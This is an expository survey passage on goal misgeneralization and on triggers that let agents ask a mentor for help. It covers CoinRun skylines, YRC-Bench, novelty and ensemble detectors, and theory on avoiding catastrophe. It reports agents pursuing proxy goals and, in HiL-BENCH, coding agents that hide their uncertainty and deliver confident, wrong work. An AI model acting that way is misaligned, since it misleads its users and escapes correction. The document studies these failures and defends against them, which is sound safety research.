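The random baseline might have done well because better timing isn't possible. To check, Trinh and colleagues built two "skylines", reference methods for estimating how good performance could be. Each is a separate policy that only chooses whether the agent or the mentor moves. They trained both with reinforcement learning, directly on levels with the coin in random places. Designers couldn't build a real safeguard this way, because they would have to know in advance what will go wrong.

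Another option would be to have people decide when the agent needs help. duo-ai's *Skyline*, a documentation page for software that handles this kind of problem, argues against it on the grounds that AI agents may not perceive the world as people do, so people may misjudge which situations an agent finds difficult. (For a misplaced coin the worry hardly applies, as anyone watching can see the character run past it.)

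One skyline received the screen image and the other received the agent's features. Both earned far more reward than any other method, including random asking. They even did better than the mentor playing alone, presumably because the mentor also makes mistakes and the agent is sometimes the better player. But they asked for help in very different places:

| Input to the skyline | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
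|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The image-based skyline comes close to an ideal trigger. It never asked for help when the coin was absent, so it raised no false alarms of that kind, and it would raise none however rare misplaced coins became. When the coin was present, it asked on only about one step in nine. Apparently the agent needs only a few well-timed moves from the mentor and can handle the rest itself.

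The feature-based skyline did the opposite and asked less often with the coin present. Suppose the coin is present on 30% of steps. Then only about 16% of this skyline's requests coincide with it:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.061}{0.3 \times 0.061 + 0.7 \times 0.134} \approx 0.16$$

Random requests for help would coincide with the coin 30% of the time. The feature-based skyline's requests did so less often, yet it got much more reward than random asking. Trinh and colleagues found that it tended to ask near ledges, where the mentor decided whether to jump and how far. The coin was on a ledge in a sizable share of its training levels, so asking there was a good way to collect coins without detecting them.

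The feature-based skyline also learned a proxy. Its rule, "ask near ledges", works as long as coins are often on ledges, but it would presumably be much less useful if most coins were on flat ground. A trigger trained with rewards can misgeneralize, as the agent did.

### Does the network represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the behaviour of the feature-based skyline that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, that would be enough to explain why the action-based triggers failed, since the coin cannot make the policy less certain if the network doesn't represent it.

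There is a good argument that the features did not plainly indicate the coin. The feature-based skyline earned its reward only from coins, and the image-based skyline shows that asking for help when the coin is present is a very effective strategy. If the features had plainly indicated the coin, reinforcement learning should have found that strategy, but it learned to ask at ledges instead. This explanation also fits the earlier evidence that the coin had almost no influence on Langosco and colleagues' critic or on Shah and colleagues' agent.

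But "at all" goes further than the data do, for three reasons.

The skyline had access only to the penultimate layer. An earlier layer could detect the coin, and later layers could then discard that information because the choice of action doesn't depend on it. *Understanding RL Vision* found that a network trained on CoinRun has features that detect various objects in the game, so networks of this kind can represent much more than the terrain. But that was a different network, so the finding doesn't settle what this one represents.

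Second, a learner can fail to use information that is available to it. The ledge strategy already earned a lot of reward, so using a faint trace of the coin could add little, and the skyline may have converged on the ledge strategy before finding that trace.

The request rates are also hard to interpret. If coins are often on ledges and the skyline asks for help near ledges, we would expect a higher request rate with the coin present, but the rate was less than half as high. Perhaps the coin is often on the screen well before the character reaches the ledge, or perhaps runs end so soon after a successful request that few such steps enter the average. The two percentages also come from different scenes, which may differ in many ways besides the coin. Two tests would be cleaner, but Trinh and colleagues report neither. One is to remove the coin from a scene and measure whether the features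 change. The other is to train a simple classifier on each layer of the network to tell whether a coin is visible.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the network doesn't represent the coin in a form that affects its actions or that the feature-based skyline learned to use. The action-based triggers fail whether or not the network detects the coin, but the distinction matters for building a better trigger. A monitor that reads an early layer might still catch the problem if that layer detects the coin. If no layer does, the monitor has to work from the screen.

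The researchers blame the training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which they say fails to capture things that are not immediately relevant to the reward. This doesn't quite fit CoinRun, where the coin was the only source of reward. The agent could ignore the coin because it was always beside the wall, which was just as good a guide to the right moves.

A maze experiment suggests that the training levels matter at least as much as the algorithm. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network often ignored the cheese and headed for the corner, but not in every maze, and the paper describes the network as pursuing several goals. If the position of the cheese sometimes changes the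 route, the network must have some information about where the cheese is. The algorithm was the same as in CoinRun, but the cheese had moved around a little during training and the coin never had. Trinh and colleagues' claim that a good strategy for asking must be tailored to the training algorithm therefore goes beyond their experiment, which used one algorithm and one game.

### Nineteen more environments

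Two of the same researchers led a much broader comparison, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested when an agent should hand control to an expert if it had encountered neither the expert nor the new conditions during training. The 19 environments are three small grid puzzles with locked doors or lava, eleven Procgen games (including CoinRun), and five tasks in which a simulated robot arm follows instructions given in words.

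They compared 23 methods, if every variant counts separately:

- always asking, never asking, and tossing a fair coin at each step;
- asking at random, at a rate chosen beforehand;
- five triggers based on the policy's outputs, including entropy and the margin between the two most likely actions;
- seven versions of Deep SVDD with different inputs;
- seven policies trained on the test conditions, which play the same role as the skylines.

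A system in use needs a single threshold, whereas Trinh and colleagues' curves covered all of them. Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds using the training levels. They made a weaker copy of the agent by giving it half as much training, or 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arm. They then had the weak copy play with the normal agent as its mentor, and for the test they used the threshold that had worked best.

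Using a weak copy is a clever way to imitate an agent that can't handle its situation, but it imitates only capability failures. In CoinRun with the coin at the right end, the weak copy and its mentor would both run right, and the mentor would just do it better. No request for help in the rehearsal could earn reward by correcting the goal, so the procedure doesn't favor a threshold that would catch a wrong goal.

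No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random again did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In 5 environments, the best method was a rule that needed no tuning, such as always asking or tossing a coin to decide whether to ask.

Danesh and colleagues tested what limited the methods by replacing one part at a time with a version that had access to the test conditions. Choosing the threshold with this access made little difference in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two clear exceptions. Replacing the trigger itself with a policy trained on the test conditions brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. A better threshold would therefore not have helped most of these triggers much, because their signals contained too little information about when help was needed. In one robot task, packing pairs of objects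 into boxes, even the worst policy trained on the test conditions scored 0.83, while the best ordinary trigger scored 0.73. The gaps in the other four robot tasks were larger.

In 15 of the 19 environments, policies trained to decide when to ask did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or its outputs. The advantage was largest in the visually rich games and robot tasks and smaller in the grid puzzles, where the agent's features already captured most of what mattered. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent that has only learned to do a task alone doesn't acquire easily extracted information about uncertainty. The comparison supports part of Trinh and colleagues' analysis.

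The two studies disagree, however, about which kind of trigger works better. Triggers based on the policy's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas novelty detection did better in the experiment with the misplaced coin. This may be partly because Danesh and colleagues left Deep SVDD at its default settings, but the kind of distribution shift probably matters more. The Procgen games changed from an easy version to a hard one, the grids became larger, and the robot arm met objects with new shapes and colours. These are changes in difficulty or appearance, and nothing in their descriptions suggests that they separate the intended goal from a proxy. The benchmark's CoinRun levels, for example, were harder but did not place the coin randomly.

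Harder obstacles should make a policy less certain of its actions, and in some environments they evidently did. In a grid puzzle where the agent must get past lava, a trigger based on the margin between the two most likely actions came close to the best performance possible. The agent was sure of its moves in the open but unsure near the lava's edge, where a wrong step was fatal. Simple triggers also did nearly as well as the trained policies in a puzzle about fetching a key to open a door, and in Climber, a game about jumping upwards between platforms. These cases are the best evidence for using action uncertainty as a trigger, but in each of them the agent knew what to aim for and might have failed to get there.

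### Robots and coding agents

Later work has moved from games to robots and language models. *INSIGHT* (2025) is about robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into actions. It compares simple thresholds on the model's uncertainty with a small network trained on labelled examples of when the robot needed help.

| Trigger | Share of requests that were needed | Share of needed requests that were made |
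|---|---|---|
| Trained network, detailed labels | 80% | 78% |
| Threshold on entropy | 32% | 82% |

The entropy threshold caught slightly more of the cases that needed help than the trained network did, but two out of three of its requests were unnecessary. These results and the accuracy figures (89% for the trained network and 48% for the threshold) imply that the robot needed help in about 27% of cases. Random requests would therefore have been right about 27% of the time, so the threshold, at 32%, was only a little better than chance. It triggered requests in 82% of the cases that called for help and in about 64% of those that didn't.

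The trained network shows that a much better trigger is possible, but training it requires labels. When the labels were less detailed, the network made only about 19% of the requests it should have. The need for labels is a serious limit for goal misgeneralization, since people can label only the failures they know about, and a designer who already had examples of the agent pursuing a proxy goal could use them to retrain the agent itself.

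*HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks from which important details had been removed, and let the agents ask for those details. The leading models of April 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks when given complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice the gaps themselves. According to Elfeki and colleagues, the agents usually gave no sign of uncertainty, filled the gaps with confident assumptions and produced plausible but wrong work.

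This resembles goal misgeneralization but isn't strictly an example of it, because the details were missing from the instructions and not from the training. An incomplete instruction fits several goals, as the CoinRun training levels did, and the agent picks one and pursues it. The main difference is that the agent can read the instruction and could in principle work out that something is missing, whereas the CoinRun policy had no way to learn that its training levels were ambiguous. Elfeki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can improve the agents' judgement about when to ask.

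Instructions can also help, though less reliably. In follow-up experiments by Scale Labs, agents got better results when given guidance on when to ask and how to phrase a question, and when repeatedly reminded that they would let the user down if they didn't ask. But no single piece of guidance was best for all agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex differed so much in how readily they asked questions that guidance could improve results in one coding tool and worsen them in another.

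## Asking for help when the situation is unfamiliar

A policy can assign high probability to one action in a situation that never arose during training. A novelty detector measures how much an input differs from the training data without using the policy's action probabilities, so its score can rise even when the policy is confident.

Image classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar pictures, so a measure of uncertainty can miss many of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 classifiers on kinds of picture that were absent from their training. Uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

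### Measuring the distance from the training data

One widely used detector relies on the Mahalanobis distance. It needs a description of each training input as a list of numbers, $x$. These can be plain measurements, such as positions and speeds, or the values in a late layer of a neural network. From the training inputs the detector computes the average list $\bar x$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. A new input then gets the score

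$$d(x) = (x-\bar x)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\bar x)$$

Take a simulated spacecraft that is coming in to land, and describe it by its height $h$ and its speed of descent $v$, each in standard deviations from the average. On a normal landing the craft is fast when it is high and slow when it is low. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, the score works out as

$$d = \frac{h^2 - 1.8\,hv + v^2}{0.19}$$

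A craft that is high and fast ($h=1$, $v=1$) scores about 1, while one that is low and fast ($h=-1$, $v=1$) scores 20. In both cases each measurement is only one standard deviation from its average, but a craft is hardly ever both low and fast on a normal landing.

The agent asks for help whenever the score exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 95% of normal inputs stay below.

A detector of this general kind can pick up a change that does not reduce an agent's confidence. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) took a controller that had learned from images to make a simulated figure walk, then made the figure's torso three or five times heavier. Such a change barely alters the images, and the planner keeps producing confident action sequences that no longer suit the body. Simple statistical models of a separate network's features still reliably distinguished normal conditions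 from changed ones.

Zhao found it much harder to use the alarm to improve behaviour. A large distance from the training data does not indicate which action to change, or in which direction. Several responses, including penalties on plans that led to unfamiliar states, either failed to improve the walking or made it worse under normal conditions. A mentor can supply the missing action, so an alarm is more useful to an agent that can ask for help than to one that must correct itself. But the heavy torso causes a capability failure, and an agent may pursue a wrong goal after much subtler changes in its input.

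### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

A CoinRun level with a misplaced coin contains only objects that also appeared in training (the coin, the ledges, the saws and the wall), but in a new arrangement.

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied a similar problem in photographs. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where 70% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 70% of the landbirds against land. They then tested whether detectors would reject two kinds of picture without birds: unrelated images, such as house numbers, and landscapes like the training backgrounds. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the bird pictures, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 0.8% of the unrelated images and 69% of the landscapes.

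They also varied how well the background predicted the bird, this time using a detector based on the classifier's outputs. It missed 60% of the landscapes when the background carried no information about the bird and 74% when the two matched in 90% of pictures, although results varied a lot between training runs. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always next to the wall. The experiment didn't test agents, but if the trend carries over to them, the levels most likely to produce a proxy goal would also produce a poor detector.

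Detectors can sometimes recognize a new combination of familiar readings. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared detectors on a lunar landing game using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. One test shuffled sensor readings over time, so that each reading remained plausible but the readings no longer fitted together. A detector that summarized several consecutive steps reached 0.999. Another test replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed observation was a normal state of the craft, and the best of eight detectors reached only 0.697.

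A detector can therefore detect a new arrangement if its description of the input records the relevant relation, which for the misplaced coin is the one between the coin and the wall. But CoinRun levels differ in many harmless ways, and there is no reason to expect a general-purpose description to give this relation more weight than any other.

### Information that training discarded

A detector that uses a trained network's features can keep irrelevant detail out of its score, but it can also lose detail that matters. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. Training likewise never requires a CoinRun agent to tell a coin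 beside the wall from the wall alone, which is consistent with Deep SVDD failing to single out the misplaced coin in Trinh and colleagues' experiment.

Li and colleagues measured how much information the features had lost by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage no real detector has. With the largest network, which had learned from pictures gathered across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on one difficult set of pictures. No choice of distance or threshold could recover that loss.

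Even when the information is retained, other variation may obscure it in a distance measure. Mahalanobis detection improved by an average of more than 10 AUROC points when the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, so a designer cannot choose them in advance.

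One remedy is to train the network with an extra category for "anything else", but this works only for surprises that designers can foresee. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

Li and colleagues' central complaint is that these detectors measure the wrong thing. A feature-based detector measures whether an input produces unusual features, but its users want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. For goal misgeneralization, even knowing that for certain would not reveal whether two goals call for different actions. A perfect novelty detector would flag a CoinRun level with a new background as well as one with a misplaced coin, though only the misplaced coin can make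 the goals conflict.

### Detectors for agents that act over time

Tests on image datasets don't capture how an agent's actions affect its later inputs, or whether a warning comes early enough to be useful. Nasvytis (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that researchers had also paid too little attention to anomalies that persist and develop over time.

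Mittag and colleagues included several of these. Their detectors learned from thirty normal runs of a trained landing agent. In each test run, one of nine faults began at step 166 of 500. Averages over the nine faults for three of the detectors show how different measures of quality can disagree:

| What the detector measures | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of abnormal steps | Average delay before the first alarm |
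|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 steps |
| Statistics of several consecutive steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 steps |
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 steps |

The detector with the best AUROC was also the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score from a held-out set of normal steps, so it rarely gave a false alarm but often raised the alarm late in the run or not at all. A run with no alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps. Lowering the threshold would have produced earlier alarms but more false ones.

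The researchers also scored normal runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. Five of the eight detectors, including the Mahalanobis one, had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68 on these runs, although nothing was wrong, because their scores tended to rise as the landing went on. An evaluation that compares early steps with late ones would count this drift as detection. The main comparison avoids this by matching each abnormal step with the same step of a normal run.

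The nine faults affect sensors, engines and physics. None of them changes where the craft should land, so we can learn little about distinguishing situations, even from the good scores.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one step in 1,000 is distinguishing, and that a detector catches 95% of those steps and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 steps there are 100 distinguishing ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 steps. The share of alarms that are real is

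$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

So about 98 of every 100 requests for help are needless. For half its alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary step in 1,000. The Mahalanobis detector had a false-alarm rate of 74% in the landing game. At that rate, roughly one alarm in 780 would be real, which is little better than picking steps at random.

Counting steps somewhat overstates the mentor's burden, because alarms come in clusters and a mentor who has checked a strange background once can ignore it for the rest of the level. It can also understate how often the detector catches a misplaced coin, because the coin may stay on the screen for many steps and give the detector several chances.

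Whether a 2% hit rate is acceptable depends on the stakes. If a useful request always prevents the harm, asking is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than about 54 times as bad as the burden of one request. A crash could easily be that bad. But this calculation assumes the mentor stays attentive, and *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can teach operators to disregard alerts.

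In their benchmark, Danesh and colleagues subtract a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step each time the agent asks for help, so with $\alpha = 1$ an agent that always asks earns about nothing. Suppose an expert earns 8 points on a typical CoinRun level of 100 steps, or 0.08 per step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent loses 0.04 points per request, or 0.8 points for twenty requests on a level. Since the coin is worth 10 points, those requests are worth making if they raise the chance of getting it by more than 8 percentage points.

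### When many agents ask at once

A fixed penalty per request is unrealistic if one event makes many agents ask for help at the same time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power failure on 20 December 2025 that cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

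According to a company statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights on the day of the blackout. The outage also caused a spike in requests for help and a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet policy centre at the university's law school, noted that some of the stationary taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

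A queue of cars waiting for help can grow quickly. Suppose 60 requests arrive each minute and remote workers can answer only 40. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Each waiting car is stopped in traffic, where it may block a fire engine.

The taxi example shows a weakness in using novelty as the trigger for asking for help, although the taxis did not have a wrong goal. Copies of one agent share the same training data, so a change that is new to one is new to all of them. Requests will be most frequent when the mentors are busiest, and a fallback that is safe for one agent may be unsafe when a thousand use it at once. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo would change its software to cope better with outages.

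### What theory can guarantee

The experiments do not show whether any rule for asking for help could be safe while requiring few requests. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analysed this question mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

At each step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, whose policy $\pi^m$ supplies the action. The number $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The agent never learns these probabilities, and the mentor's answers are its only feedback. Multiplying the probabilities over $T$ steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is how far its chance falls short of the mentor's:

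$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.90, the regret is 0.09. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is a product over all steps, so small risks accumulate. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at every step has less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 steps. The total risk therefore has to become small, not just the average risk per step.

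The first theorem shows that if the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero as $T$ grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would be safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent cannot infer from one section which action is safe in another.

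Suppose a million steps are divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent makes 1,000 requests for help. At least 9,000 sections then contain no request, and the agent can only guess in those. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025%, the agent's chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The second theorem is positive, and requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class of policies that an agent can learn. One version of "learnable" is that some learning method makes at most a fixed number of mistakes in predicting the mentor, however long it runs and whatever inputs arrive. A weaker condition suffices if the inputs are partly random and not too concentrated. Regret and the rate of asking then both fall to zero as $T$ grows. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible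 Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general form of the rule that achieves this:

1. A learning method proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar stored input for which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance to it is at most $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.

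The agent also asks at random now and then, so that the learning method keeps improving.

The rule needs an assumption that the researchers call local generalization. If the mentor's action was right for an earlier input $x'$, using it for the present input $x$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

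The learning method keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits how much each one adds to the risk of catastrophe. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 20 mistakes, the total added risk is at most 0.02.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a world where some choices are permanent. In its motivating example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't safely learn which is better by trying them, but a mentor can show it. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's and, as in the earlier result, its rate of asking for help falls to zero.

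These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too. The researchers also state that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must compute distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect novelty detector, and it may need to ask for help very often. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the bound on the rate of asking over $T$ steps shrinks only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, which could be large, the bound after a million steps is 10% for $n=2$ and 53% for $n=10$.

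### The rule beside a misplaced coin

The agent in these theorems starts with no goal and learns only from the mentor, but it can still face CoinRun's ambiguity. After many ordinary levels with the mentor's help, policies that go right and policies that get the coin fit the mentor's answers equally well. When the coin is moved, the learning method may therefore propose running right. Only the distance check can then prevent the mistake, and whether it does depends on how the agent measures distance.

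Suppose first that the agent compares screens pixel by pixel, and that a screen might have 4,096 pixels, of which the coin covers 20. If each changed pixel adds 1 to the squared distance, a screen that differs from a stored one only by the coin is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ away. A new background that changes half the pixels is about 45 away. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the agent asks for help when it sees the new background but runs past the coin without asking. With $\varepsilon = 4$, it asks beside the coin, but also at any screen that differs from every relevant stored one by more than 16 pixels. In a game with an almost unlimited supply of levels, that is nearly every screen. Local generalization can hold here, but only with a large $L$, and the agent then has to ask for help more often.

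Suppose instead that the agent measures distance using features that leave out the coin. The screens with and without the coin are then at distance zero, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero for every $L$. If missing the coin does irreparable harm, the left-hand side is not zero, so the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The agent never asks about the coin, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

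The rule works well if the description lists the positions of the objects on the screen. A coin in the middle of a level is then far from every stored input, so the agent asks for help as soon as the coin appears, before passing it. The mentor jumps and the agent stores the answer. The agent can soon handle similar screens without help.

Plaut and colleagues make the same point with X-rays. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable description would have to place the two far apart. Closeness must reflect what matters to the mentor. The designers of a CoinRun agent would only have to know that the coin's position might matter, not that the coin is the goal. They could include every object to be safe, but five objects with two coordinates each make ten numbers, and with ten numbers the bound still allows requests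 on about half the steps in a million-step run.

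## Disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well

The distance rule fails when the agent's description of the screen leaves out the coin. Comparing several policies trained on the same levels does not require choosing a description. If one policy has learned to get the coin and another has learned to go right, they choose different moves beside a misplaced coin, even if each is certain of its move.

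### Many models, one test score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. These models can behave very differently on other kinds of data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the network's initial weights and other chance elements of training, may determine which model a designer gets. The researchers found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

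In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar kinds of sentence, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested whether the copies could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies.

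Ordinary test scores would not have revealed which copy was worst. But running the worst and best copies side by side would have shown that they disagreed on about two thirds of the swaps. On the remaining third, both would have given the same wrong answer.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the wrong rule does better in training than the right one. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the pictures did not show, so the most accurate classifier on the training pictures had to use the ink. Every model that fit the training data well would then use it, so comparing those models would not reveal the problem.

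### Separating conflict from hesitation

A group of models trained for the same task is called an ensemble. Suppose it has $M$ members, that member $m$ gives the possible actions probabilities $p_m$, and that $\bar p$ is the average of these. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

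The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as the standard way to separate aleatoric uncertainty (the average) from epistemic uncertainty (the disagreement).

In the earlier example of a coin on a ledge above the character, a decisive policy gives one of the four moves a probability of 0.97, and a hesitant one gives "right" and "jump" 0.49 each. Both policies give every other move 0.01.

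| Two policies beside the ledge | Total | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is sure of "right", the other of "jump" | 1.14 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Both hesitate between "right" and "jump" | 1.14 bits | 1.14 bits | 0 |
| Both are sure of "right" | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits | 0 |

The total is the same in the first two rows, so only the split shows that two confident policies conflict. In the last row, both policies are about to run past the coin, but the total and the disagreement are no higher than on open ground.

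*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that the disagreement term measures conflict between the models' predictions more than lack of knowledge. Conflict is still a useful trigger for caution. The objection matters when the term is zero, because models with the same gaps in their knowledge will agree and so won't trigger caution.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also trigger a stop without a separate entropy threshold. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that draws an output from the average of several models' distributions and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probabilities the models assign to it. With two models, the acceptance probability is the smaller of their two probabilities for the output, divided by the average of the two. If the algorithm accepts nothing within a set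 number of draws, it abstains.

The algorithm is meant for generated text and images, but it works the same way on the two decisive policies. When both put nearly all their probability on "right", it accepts every draw. When one favors "right" and the other "jump" just as strongly, it accepts only 4% of draws, so it abstains 96% of the time if allowed a single draw. Its safety guarantee is relative to the safest models in the group, so the guarantee doesn't help if all the models run past the coin.

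### Why separately trained models agree

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the right answer. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested how this affects ensembles, using artificial data. When several features were equally simple and equally informative, separately trained networks relied on different ones, and combining five networks improved accuracy by roughly 15%, while combining ten improved it by roughly 20%. When one feature was simpler than the rest, the networks made mistakes on the same inputs, and accuracy stayed at 75% whether the ensemble had three, five or ten members.

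The bird pictures show the same effect. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used training pictures in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Each model's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using a few labelled pictures to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

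"Go right" is probably simpler to learn than "get the coin". Three research groups separately trained CoinRun agents, and all of them run past a misplaced coin, so the members of an ordinary ensemble of such agents would probably all run past it too.

### What the random seed changes

Some proxy goals vary from one training run to the next. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a smaller version of the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Each training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so it was practical to repeat the training many times, changing only the random seed.

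Their first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Faced with a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, the agents split: many preferred the line and others the gem. Most agents remained competent in both tests. (A competent agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and one moving at random needed 96.)

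The researchers attribute the split to how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either grid, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Agents that happened to rely on the green grid would tend to go to a green line, while those that relied on the red grid would barely detect it. The evidence is good but incomplete, because an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained only about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

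An ensemble of these agents would have raised an alarm over the green line and mostly kept quiet over the red one. In general, if a fraction $q$ of training runs produces one goal and the rest produce another, an ensemble of $M$ agents contains both goals with probability

$$1-(1-q)^M-q^M$$

If training runs split evenly between two goals, an ensemble of five agents has a 94% chance of including both. The chance falls to 23% if one run in twenty learns the second goal, and it can be far lower if the second goal is rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An ensemble of five would have about a 1% chance of including an agent that rare, and a 50% chance would require 355 agents.

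Training that many agents is seldom practical. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an indicator that needs only one training run. In 18 simulated control tasks, the gap between two critics early in a run predicted how much the critics from separate runs would differ ($R^2 = 0.77$). This indicator identifies tasks on which training runs tend to diverge, but a safeguard has to identify the moments when two goals call for different actions.

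### Language models that fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even language models built by different companies show substantial agreement in their wrong answers, and that this agreement is higher among more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

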